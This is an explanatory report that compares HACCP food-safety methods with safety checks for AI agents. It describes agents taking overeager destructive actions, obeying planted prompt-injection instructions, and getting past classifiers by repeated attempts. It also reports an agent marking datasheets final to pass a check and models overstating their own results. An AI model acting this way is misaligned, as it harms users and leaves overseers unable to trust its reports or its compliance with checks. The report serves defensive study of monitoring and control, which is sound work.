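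The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. This implies a false-alarm rate of 0.9% if the users were always right, but some may have approved requests without reading them. Dangerous requests are rare in OpenAI's traffic, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure misses. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions, but that figure covers only three kinds of attack. The rate falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and tampering with data, although the researchers considered many of the additional missed actions too minor to block. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

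People do much worse, at least when they approve one command after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

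The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about the damage. Ordinary users may not be much more careful, though. They approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they read the plans but approve commands without reading them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because a model graded the sessions and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

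Results can change a lot with the choice of attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the attacks worked on three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% worked on Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and provides little evidence of how well the check works.

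In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. That is roughly a threefold reduction, far less than OpenAI's own tests suggest. Anthropic paid for this test of a competitor's product, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, but a company should still be wary of applying either developer's figures to its own office.

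### Counting in decimal reductions

A check that lets through a tenth of the harmful actions achieves one decimal reduction (1D), the unit food technologists use to measure how well a process kills bacteria. The published checks look weak compared with the 5D target for *Salmonella*, a 100,000-fold reduction.

| Control | Test | Harm that gets through | Reduction | Decimal reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
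| Paid testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 dangerous commands | 86% | 1.2-fold | 0.06 |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | The same commands | 11% | 9-fold | 1.0 |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 6-fold | 0.8 |
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 18-fold | 1.2 |
| Automatic review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| Automatic review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Planted instructions, three kinds of attack | 0.7% | 143-fold | 2.2 |
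| Cooking | 5D target | 0.001% | 100,000-fold | 5 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because raw meat may contain millions of bacteria while agents seldom attempt anything harmful. The important measure is how much harm remains. With ten harmful actions a day, a tenfold reduction leaves one a day. To reach one every 1,000 days, the company would need a 10,000-fold reduction, or four decimal reductions.

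Five checks that each catch 90% would in theory achieve five decimal reductions, since 0.1^5 is 0.00001. But if each check also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, together they would flag about 4.9% of them (1 − 0.99^5), or 49,000 a day in the example.

This multiplication assumes that the checks make their mistakes independently. In the usual model of cooking, each second of heat kills the same fraction of the surviving bacteria. But harmful actions that pass one check are more likely to pass the next, because they tend to be the ones that look harmless. Suppose 2% of harmful actions look harmless to any model, perhaps because nothing in the text shows where a price came from. Five checks would then let through slightly more than 2%, a reduction of about 50-fold instead of 100,000-fold, and a sixth check would barely help.

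In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped 13.6% of those, or about 16. According to Anthropic, they stopped only six, so putting a person behind the classifier would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. Six is a small number, but a shortfall this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Two checks that use the same model could easily share even more of their mistakes.

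A limit that depends on judgment is better paired with one that can be counted. A cap of 50 deletions applies however reasonable the deletions look, so it still works when the model has misunderstood the situation.

### Operational prerequisite programmes

ISO 22000, the international standard for food-safety management, has a category that may suit judged limits, called the operational prerequisite programme. Like a critical control point, it controls a significant hazard. Under the 2018 edition, a critical limit has to be measurable, but the "action criterion" of an operational prerequisite programme can be something a person can observe.

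For example, a bakery might make biscuits with nuts and then plain ones on the same line. It cleans the line in between, and production restarts only after an inspector has checked that no residue is visible. General cleaning is an ordinary prerequisite programme, but this cleaning protects people with allergies from a specific and serious hazard, so the bakery monitors it and responds if it fails.

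A plant that breaches a critical limit has to treat the affected food as potentially unsafe, whereas one that misses an action criterion first works out what the failure means for the food's safety.

Judged limits seem to belong in this category, because a model's verdict on an email is more like the inspector's verdict on the line than a thermometer reading. The fit is imperfect because a model may judge the same email differently after a small change in wording, while two inspectors would usually agree about visible residue. The model also has to infer harm from context it may not have, rather than look for the hazard itself as the inspector does.

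ISO's stricter division is more useful for agents than the Codex Alimentarius or NACMCF approach, because it discourages a company from treating a score of 0.7 as if it were a measured temperature like 155°F. Codex accepts observable criteria, and NACMCF allows limits that depend on aroma or appearance, so judged limits arguably qualify as critical limits under both.

Under ISO 22000, teams also assess how likely a control is to fail and how serious the result would be. A check that misses 10% of harmful actions is therefore a poor sole defence against a severe hazard. Large payments and bulk deletions should also have a countable limit or require human approval. Anthropic similarly recommends that people using its product still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

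Some limits that look absolute still depend on judgement. Auto mode's classifier should never approve actions in the "hard denies" category, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but it has to recognise that an action belongs in that category. Anthropic makes this easier by giving the classifier facts that a program can look up, such as whether code is being sent to a public or private destination.

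### A guarantee for the whole system

Error rates for separate checks do not show how often a whole task goes right. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to combine them. It argues that no single check can establish that an agent is safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times.

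Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. It has three layers of protection:

1. The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It might reject a visit during rest hours.
2. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those that the designers approved. It blocks a visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there.
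3. The functional layer monitors the robot as it moves and makes it wait if a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer has a contract under which, if its assumptions are true, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. That guarantee supplies the next layer's assumptions. The office agent could use a similar arrangement when an employee asks it to delete old drafts. One layer would check that the employee is allowed to delete them, another would check whether they are evidence in a lawsuit, and a third would count the deletions as they happen.

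The paper's illustrative probabilities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the layers fail in 5%, 10% and 8% of tasks. At worst these failures never overlap, and they affect 23% of tasks in total. The probability that all three guarantees hold is therefore at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

This lower bound holds whether or not the layers fail independently. A company that knows how often each layer succeeds on tasks that passed the earlier layers can multiply those rates to get the exact figure. If the first layer succeeds in 95% of tasks, and the next two succeed in 94% and 96% of the tasks that reach them, the figure is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857.

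All three layers in this design have to work because each guards against something different, whereas with stacked checks it is enough for one to catch the harm. If the operational layer drops to 0.75, the lower bound falls to 0.62, and improving both other layers to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73.

One of the paper's formulas is wrong. It is supposed to give a better lower bound by adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and in the example it gives 0.830. That is higher than the exact value for the same inputs, 0.826, so it can't be a lower bound. The formula omits the probability that all three layers fail at once, which makes it an upper bound. The simpler lower bound of 0.77 is unaffected.

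The guarantee holds only if the request comes from an authorised user, the designers express everything that matters in the contracts, and the company knows each layer's probability. Bensalem and colleagues explain that those probabilities are hard to estimate. Each step of a task depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical methods for independent trials don't apply, and the estimates must be redone when the model changes. The framework also covers only one agent at a time.

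The paper contains no experiments and describes its bounds as a target for certification "rather than deployable certificates". Its most useful idea for the office agent is probably to check each fact when it becomes available. The probability would mean little for an agent whose tasks next month may differ from the tasks used to estimate it.

### What to do after a breach

NACMCF says a HACCP plan should name the person responsible for corrective action. Suppose the invoice agent misreads 1,250.00 as 125,000 and the payment exceeds the limit for that supplier. The program holds the payment, and an accountant compares it with the invoice and corrects the amount. The accountant then has to find out why the agent misread the invoice. If the supplier's new invoice layout caused the mistake, the agent may have misread other invoices with that layout, including some whose payments stayed under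 the limit. Someone should check those invoices and record the result.

Coding agents respond to a breach more simply. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Anthropic says that after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and involve a person, or end the session if nobody is there. OpenAI instructs Codex to find "a materially safer path" or ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials.

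This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it is only part of a corrective action. The product handles the blocked action but does not trace its cause or check earlier actions for the same problem. A planted instruction that led the agent to attempt one leak may already have led to another that the classifier missed.

Repeated attempts also weaken a judged limit. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that keeps trying has a 43% chance of getting one through before three consecutive blocks stop it (1 − 0.83^3). The real chance is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to judge similar attempts in the same way. For severe hazards, it would be safer to stop the agent after the first block.

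A food plant can hold suspect patties in the warehouse. An agent's builder can only partly reproduce this hold, by staging the agent's work, undoing it or halting the agent.

Staging, which holds an agent's actions before they take effect, is the closest equivalent to holding food in a warehouse before release. Payments wait in a queue, and emails to outsiders might wait ten minutes in an outbox. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a problem. If the company reviews alarms once a day, a ten-minute delay won't help unless an alarm automatically extends it.

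Undoing an agent's mistake can restore files and records, but it doesn't undo what people have already done because of it. If the agent puts wrong prices in a spreadsheet and a salesperson quotes them to a client, restoring the spreadsheet doesn't correct the quotation. The corrective action should therefore include finding out who used the work.

Halting an agent prevents further harm but doesn't undo its earlier actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system that tracks and stops models running on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the halting system itself fails, which is a sensible default, much like holding back food when the oven thermometer breaks.

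An agent that acts every ten seconds could take three more actions in those 35 seconds, and 1,200 such agents, as many as ran in the Hugging Face attack, could take 3,600. The delay before the decision may be longer, as with the 30-minute monitoring lag that Carlucci and colleagues examined.

Thirty-five seconds is fast for a large research system, but an agent can send an email in about a second. The halt is useful against a long attack or a mass deletion, but a single leak or payment has to be blocked before it goes out. OpenAI's system covers only OpenAI's research computers, so a company with an office agent needs its own way to stop the agent, such as a single switch that cancels all the agent's passwords and freezes its outbox.

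## How well language models write hazard analyses

A HACCP team writes its plan before production starts. That suits the invoice agent, whose tasks are much alike. For the general office agent, a company could write part of the plan after an employee types an instruction and before the agent acts. No human team could work that fast, so a language model would have to do the analysis.

### Analysing each task as it arrives

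Two papers supply most of the parts for such a procedure. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, derive safety rules for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, starting from the people it could affect. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which a language model carries out STPA while an ordinary program makes sure that it skips no questions. Combined and adapted to the office agent, their methods would work like this:

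1. A program collects the instruction, the agent's tools and permissions, and the company's standing list of unacceptable losses.
2. The agent drafts a plan as a list of tool calls but carries out none of them.
3. A separate model names the people the task could affect and what each of them could lose.
4. For every planned action, the program asks STPA's four questions. The model must answer each with a specific hazard or a reason why there is none.
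5. The model proposes a control for each hazard. The program turns it into a rule that blocks an action, requires one, allows one, or asks a person first.
6. The agent carries out the plan under those rules. If it wants to do something outside the plan, the program sends the new action back to step 4.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to arrange interviews with three job candidates. The plan has four actions: read the applications, check the interviewer's calendar, add the interviews to it, and send the invitations. That makes 16 questions, and those about the last action might produce these answers.

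| Question about sending the invitations | Hazard |
|---|---|
| What if the agent doesn't do it? | The candidates miss their interviews |
| What if it does? | A single message to all three shows each candidate who the others are |
| What if it does it too early or too late? | The invitations go out before the interviewer has agreed to the times |
| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | The agent stops after two invitations and the third candidate hears nothing |

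If the agent handled 300 such tasks a day, the model would write 4,800 answers. An expert who spent 30 seconds on each would need 40 hours, so people could check only a sample. The agent would usually rely on an analysis that nobody had read, whereas in a food company experts write the plan and others review it before anyone relies on it.

The fixed questions ensure that the model is asked each one, but it may not give a complete answer. When Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool with the model DeepSeek-V3, eight answers were cut off, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". It logged this so an engineer could find the gaps later, but an agent about to send an email should treat a missing answer as a reason to stop.

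Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because they think it is too hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. Analysing each task separately partly avoids this problem, since the agent's job is narrow during any one task. Their example still shows how much the model writing the analysis would have to notice. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues the reason.

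Researchers wrote a rule that no email may contain information that should be kept private from its recipient, then used software to check the rule in a formal model of the agent. Without the rule, the software quickly found ways for private data to leak. With it, the software found none in any sequence of steps up to a set length. This is good evidence that such a rule can work once somebody has thought of the hazard, but the check didn't test whether a language model would have thought of it.

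### Tests on food

Food is a sensible place to start testing language models, because experts already know most of the answers. Food companies haven't waited for test results before using chatbots. In a 2026 survey in Food Safety Insights, people in the industry reported using them to help with hazard analysis and to draft or revise HACCP plans. The magazine Food in Canada advises giving the chatbot the ingredients and the process, because asking only about the risks of "hot dogs" gets a generic answer.

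The University of Idaho has published two bulletins on how well this works. For *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?* (2024), the food-safety specialist Janna Verburg-Hamlett asked ChatGPT to analyse the hazards of raw milk as an ingredient, draft a policy on good manufacturing practices, and write a cleaning procedure for a commercial mixer. Verburg-Hamlett later wrote that some results were promising but others "fell significantly short".

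The second bulletin, *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, came out in February 2026 and tested GPT-4o on three prerequisite-programme documents. The prompts were a sentence or two long. One was a request for a pest-management programme that would meet customer and US regulatory requirements. Verburg-Hamlett graded each section of the answers, giving 1 point for correct, 0.5 for potentially misleading and 0 for incorrect. Many sections received 0.75, which is not on the published scale.

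| Document | Points | Score | Examples of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier questionnaire | 5.75 of 7 | 82.1% | Too little on allergens, nothing on how to read lot codes |
| Pest-control programme | 7.75 of 9 | 86.1% | Bait stations inside the plant |
| Internal audit policy | 10.75 of 11 | 97.7% | Yearly audits only for "key" areas |

Most of the faults were omissions. The questionnaire, for example, asked suppliers whether they had a HACCP plan, although US law may now require a broader food-safety plan. The bait stations were a worse mistake, because a food plant should use only live traps indoors. But the same section also gave some good advice on prevention, so the mistake lowered the programme's score by no more than half a point out of nine. An average score like this would be a poor way to judge a hazard analysis, because one omission can matter more than everything the model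 got right.

The scores are also rough, because they came from a single grader who sometimes gave a section full marks while recommending additions to it. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is well behind current models. On the other hand, the tasks were fairly easy. Pest-control programmes are similar across plants, and the model had plenty of published examples to learn from, whereas a hazard analysis has to fit a particular process.

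*Can ChatGPT Reflect Professional HACCP Judgments?* (Konstantinidi, Stavropoulou and colleagues, August 2026) reports a Greek study that put the same 18 questions to 90 professionals and GPT-4.1. The model answered each question 30 times in each of five roles, such as auditor or kitchen worker. The questions asked for opinions on what makes HACCP hard to apply, what its benefits are, and how useful AI might be, and none required identifying a hazard.

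On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's average rating was 4.51 and the professionals' was 4.31. Their ratings of HACCP's benefits were close. The model rated AI more favorably than the professionals did, and the widest gap among the AI questions was about using chatbots in HACCP decisions. It also rated the burden of paperwork lower. Konstantinidi and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that a model can do HACCP work, and call for tests on realistic cases with known answers.

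Consumer product recalls provide one such test, because they show which products turned out to be dangerous. *RECALL-MM* (2025) had a language model predict products' hazards from descriptions of their appearance, then compared the predictions with actual recalls. The model did well on choking (0.93) and crashes (0.91). But it rarely predicted poisoning for products such as children's toys, probably because a toxic substance isn't visible in a picture, just as a leaked price is hard to recognise from the text of an email.

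### Tests on engineered systems

Engineers began testing chatbots on hazard analysis soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) described three increasingly complex versions of a water heater to ChatGPT. They then asked it 78 questions based on STPA, such as whether switching on the heater too early could make the water leaving the tank hotter than 90°C. The two researchers, who knew STPA well, classified every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

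| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Incorrect words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 11% |
| Intermediate | 28 | 20 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 36% |

Overall, 64% of the answers contained something useful and 59% contained something incorrect. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the inflow valve had no effect on the temperature of the water leaving the tank, although incoming water can cool it. The answers got worse for more complex heaters, which is worrying because even the most complex one is far simpler than an office. However, the model was an early one, and the researchers found that its faulty reasoning often gave them ideas of their own.

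The experiment hardly tested whether ChatGPT could discover hazards, because Diemert and Weber named the dangerous events themselves and told it there were no others. When they left out that last statement in preliminary trials, ChatGPT suggested more events, such as the water freezing in the tank.

Two years later the results looked much better. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and lists of losses and hazards. It wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios that could lead to harm. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the scenarios useful and none incorrect.

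The second result probably overstates how well the model did. The lists given to the model included hazards from other systems in the same textbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those systems. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, including one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data, even though the analysis was of aircraft brakes. Counting those 22 as not useful leaves 27 useful scenarios out of 50, or 54%. The example also comes from a published handbook that the model may have seen in training. The reviewers judged only what the model wrote, so they could not count the hazards it missed.

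Models differ widely in how many unsafe control actions they list. Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool with five models on a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The study had no expert list for comparison, so it is unclear how many real hazards GPT-4o missed or how many of Claude's entries were not real hazards. Part of the difference probably arose because each model first drew its own control structure, and any action missing from that structure was not analyzed. The office agent's tool calls would come from its plan, which would remove this source of error but not the others.

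In the same study, giving the model 21 specific rules for hazard analysis raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke bad habits, such as inventing a safety standard. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

Chemical engineers use HAZOP, in which a team takes each section of a plant and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to flow, temperature and pressure to list possible deviations. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), AI agents wrote a HAZOP for an ammonia plant. They divided the plant into 16 sections and listed 67 deviations, 72 scenarios and 46 recommended actions. No HAZOP team has reviewed the analysis, and every entry still has the status "proposed", so its accuracy is unknown. It may well be too short, because the agents averaged about four deviations per section, and applying just "more"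 and "less" to flow, temperature and pressure gives six. However, they may have left out deviations that didn't matter.

A reviewer of the same project found equipment datasheets that had been marked as final to pass an automatic check, even though the rules said they should remain drafts until someone had checked them. A model could take the same shortcut in the per-task procedure by filling in all 16 answers without working through any of them.

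### Judging how serious a hazard is

Rating hazards seems harder for models than listing them. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of AI tools for failure mode analysis, reports that language models speed up the writing and suggest new failures but are inconsistent when they rate a failure's severity, frequency and ease of detection.

The best measurements come from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from real projects in which certified engineers had analysed what would happen if a car accelerated without the driver's command. The cases differ in road, weather, speed and traffic. For each test case, nine models described the dangerous event and the people at risk, then rated how often the situation arises, how severe the injuries would be, and how easily the driver could avoid them.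 A standard table converts these three ratings into a risk class, from QM, which needs no special safety measures, through A, B and C to D, the highest.

The models nearly always identified the people at risk. They were much worse at matching the engineers' account of how the accident would happen, where the best score was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tended to leave out details such as curves, slippery surfaces and poor visibility. That score may be a little too low, because in one example the engineers' answer includes a downhill road that isn't in the scenario printed in the paper.

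For the risk class, the researchers used the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's uses of a class that are right, and R is the share of the true cases in that class that it finds. A model that found half the class C cases and was right half the time it said "C" would score 0.5 for that class. Averaging over the classes gives the rare ones as much weight as the common ones. The best average was 0.261, from GPT-5.5. A few simple rules, such as assuming the worst injuries whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

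When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models put 41.0% of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C into the harmless class QM, compared with 14.9% when they answered directly. They also rated some cases too high. In one, a car was already slowing down 33 metres from a pedestrian or cyclist. The model assumed that the driver could hardly avoid a collision and chose class D, while the engineers chose B.

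SAFARI covers only one malfunction, which the models were given, so it doesn't test whether they could have discovered it. Its results still suggest that an office agent's model could list possible hazards while the company decides in advance how seriously to take them, for instance by treating every large payment and bulk deletion as severe. The model would then have fewer chances to dismiss a real danger.

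### How well human teams do

A model that misses a fifth of the hazards would be an improvement if trained people missed a third, but reliable figures for people are hard to find. *Re-thinking the HACCP team* (Wallace, Holyoak and colleagues, 2012) looked at what team members know and how they reach decisions. Wallace and colleagues' 2014 paper, *HACCP: the difficulty with Hazard Analysis*, points out that a team can't specify effective controls for hazards it has not identified and understood, and that knowledge of what makes HACCP succeed is limited.

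People misjudge hazards, as many meat companies did with *E. coli* O157:H7 before the Conagra recall. Textbook answers can also have gaps. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to connect hazards with losses in the STPA handbook's examples, it connected non-patients' exposure to radiation with physical injury to them, a link missing from the handbook.

Experts may rate hazards more consistently than models do. In the SAFARI project, two engineers reviewed each case separately and agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions. All of the models did far worse, but the comparison favors the engineers because they reviewed finished analyses, while the models had to write theirs from scratch.

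None of these studies had a model and a trained team analyze the same unfamiliar system and then counted the hazards each missed. Until one does, a company can't know whether a model's analysis is worse than one its own staff would write. For most of an office agent's tasks, though, staff realistically wouldn't write one.

### Models judging agents' own tasks

The evidence closest to the per-task procedure is from Tang, Li and colleagues' *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025). They ran agents on simulated tasks with tools such as email and file storage, collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky, and used each run to test nine models in three ways.

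| What the model had to do | Share of cases passed |
|---|---|
| Say whether the action was risky, given a general description | Over 98% |
| Say whether the run was risky, given the full record | 60.3% to 88.4% |
| Take over just before the risky action and continue safely | 4.8% to 25.6% |

For example, a model might know that deleting files without checking their importance is dangerous, but miss such a deletion in a long record of tool calls, and delete files this way itself when it is the agent. The middle row matters most for a hazard analysis. Even the best model missed 11.6% of the risky runs, so as a safeguard it would achieve slightly less than one decimal reduction.

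Every run in the test was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the results don't measure false alarms on harmless tasks. The researchers also chose runs in which earlier agents had gone wrong, so the figures in the bottom row are much worse than they would be for ordinary office work. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Among them, more capable models were no better at acting on the risks they could identify.

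Tang and colleagues then added a separate check, in which the same model reviewed each proposed action after turning the record into a general description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued safely in 18.3% of cases on its own, 55.2% with safety instructions and 79.6% with the check. This supports giving the analysis to a separate model, as the per-task procedure does. It also suggests describing the plan in general terms first, but the description would have to keep the facts that make the action dangerous. "The agent deletes old drafts" is a fair summary of a task that destroys evidence in a lawsuit, and the SAFARI models made many of their mistakes by dropping this kind of detail.

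*EMBGuard* (2026) tests whether models can name the specific hazard in a robot's task, but it scores only the tasks the model has already recognised as risky. The score can therefore overstate how many hazards a model finds. For example, a model that recognised 80% of the risky tasks and named the right hazard in 90% of those would score 90% but find only 72% of the hazards.

Naming a hazard doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid it either. In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a model's predicted hazard category did not determine whether its actions dealt with the risk. *OSGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in computer agents. Its tests used ordinary computer tasks that an agent could already complete, changed so that a careless approach would do harm. The agent reached its goal in every run but broke at least one safety constraint in 37.8% of them. Adding a guardrail model that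 could intervene helped only slightly.

An office agent should therefore keep its payment caps, approvals and deletion limits even when a model has analysed the task and found no hazards. The per-task analysis should never remove a restriction, and is best used to add them, such as by requiring separate invitations for the three candidates.

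## Testing whether an automated hazard analysis can be trusted

A food company validates a HACCP plan and then uses it for millions of patties. The office agent would use each per-task analysis once and discard it, so nobody could validate the analyses one by one. The company running the agent instead has to test the model that writes them, along with its prompts and the program around it.

A reasonable procedure has five tests, starting with the cheapest:

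1. Experts grade the hazards that the model lists.
2. Testers plant hazards in trial tasks and count how many the model finds.
3. The model analyses situations that led to real incidents after its training data ended.
4. People and the model analyse the same tasks separately, and the company compares their lists.
5. The company runs a trial to find out whether agents that follow the analyses do less harm.

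A model that does badly on the first two isn't worth the cost of the others.

### Expert grading

The experts might take 200 of the hazards the model lists in a day and decide whether each is real and specific enough to act on. If 180 pass, the true share is probably between 86% and 94%.

The experts should not know which entries came from the model. The company can mix in hazards that its own staff wrote, plus a few that sound plausible but are false. An expert who accepts the false ones is probably not reading carefully.

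Two experts should grade each entry, but the share on which they agree can be misleading. If each accepted 90% of entries at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the agreement between the experts and c the agreement expected by chance. Experts who agree on 85% of entries would have a kappa of only 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

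Grading the listed hazards shows how many are real, but not how many are missing. A model that listed three obvious hazards and stopped could score 100%. The experts should therefore also grade the answers in which the model found no hazard and gave a reason, where omissions are most likely. They should list the task's hazards themselves before reading the model's reasons.

### Why a model should not grade its own analysis

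Experts are expensive, so a company will be tempted to let the model grade the analysis. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference would tend to rate its own hazard analysis above a more complete one from the company's staff.

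Switching to a more capable model may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

Even an unbiased model would tend to miss the same hazards when grading an analysis as when writing one. A model from another developer might find some of them, but it would probably miss many of the same hazards, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

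Models can also misread their own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models that tried to invent a training method achieved at most 15% of the gain from a human-invented one, and they overstated the results in their write-ups.

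Testers can still use a model for narrower jobs. If they already know the right answer, the model can compare the analysis with it, and people can check a sample of those comparisons.

### Planted hazards

Food laboratories can test a cooking step by adding a known number of bacteria to the food and counting the survivors. Testers can do something similar with an office agent by copying the company's folders, mailboxes and contacts and hiding a hazard in each of 300 tasks. In one task, an employee asks the agent to delete old drafts from a folder that also contains a letter from a customer's lawyer.

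Each task needs a harmless twin that is identical except for the hazard, in this case the same folder without the letter. A model that warns about lawsuits whenever anyone deletes anything will find the planted hazard, but it will give the same warning for the twin. The model should get credit only if it warns about the hazardous task and not about its twin.

The main weakness of this test is that people can plant only hazards they have thought of. If the team that wrote the model's instructions also writes the test, the same hazards may be missing from both, so a separate team should plant the hazards. The planted signs may also be too easy to find. In a real office, only a colleague in the legal department may know about the lawsuit, in which case no model could find the hazard from the files. Testers should count such cases separately, because a better model would not help. The company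 would need to give the agent more information or require someone to approve the deletion.

Suppose the model finds all 300 hazards. If it really misses a share p of them, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Finding all 300 hazards in a test shows only, with 95% confidence, that the model misses fewer than about 1% of such hazards. This bound comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of hazards tested when none are missed. The 3 is used because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

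To show that an automated hazard analysis misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 hazards, which would match the 5D target for *Salmonella*, testers would need to plant about 300,000 hazards and have the analysis catch all of them. If each hazard took ten minutes to prepare and check, one person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. If the analysis missed one, the testers would need to plant about 474,000 hazards in total.

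Another model could write the tasks much faster, but the rule requires independent trials from the same mix of hazards that the agent will encounter in use. Versions of the lawyer's letter would not be independent of one another, so a test with 300,000 of them would be closer to one trial than to 300,000.

The same rule helps interpret other clean results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Such a result is stronger evidence when it covers more trials, but after 300 clean trials, a model might still commit sabotage in nearly 1% of similar situations.

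### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some researchers try to estimate the rate of rare failures from near misses instead of waiting for the failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model may give different answers to the same question. A question that got a safe answer once may get a harmful one if asked 10,000 times. Each question therefore has a probability p of getting a harmful answer, even if testers never see one.

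The more questions people ask, the higher the p of the worst one is likely to be. To forecast how high, the researchers convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above a threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

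In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in the number of questions cuts the logarithm of p by a third. The testers measure the first two rows and forecast the others.

| Number of questions | Typical p of the worst question | How the testers know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measurement |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measurement |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

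Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated questions for each. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

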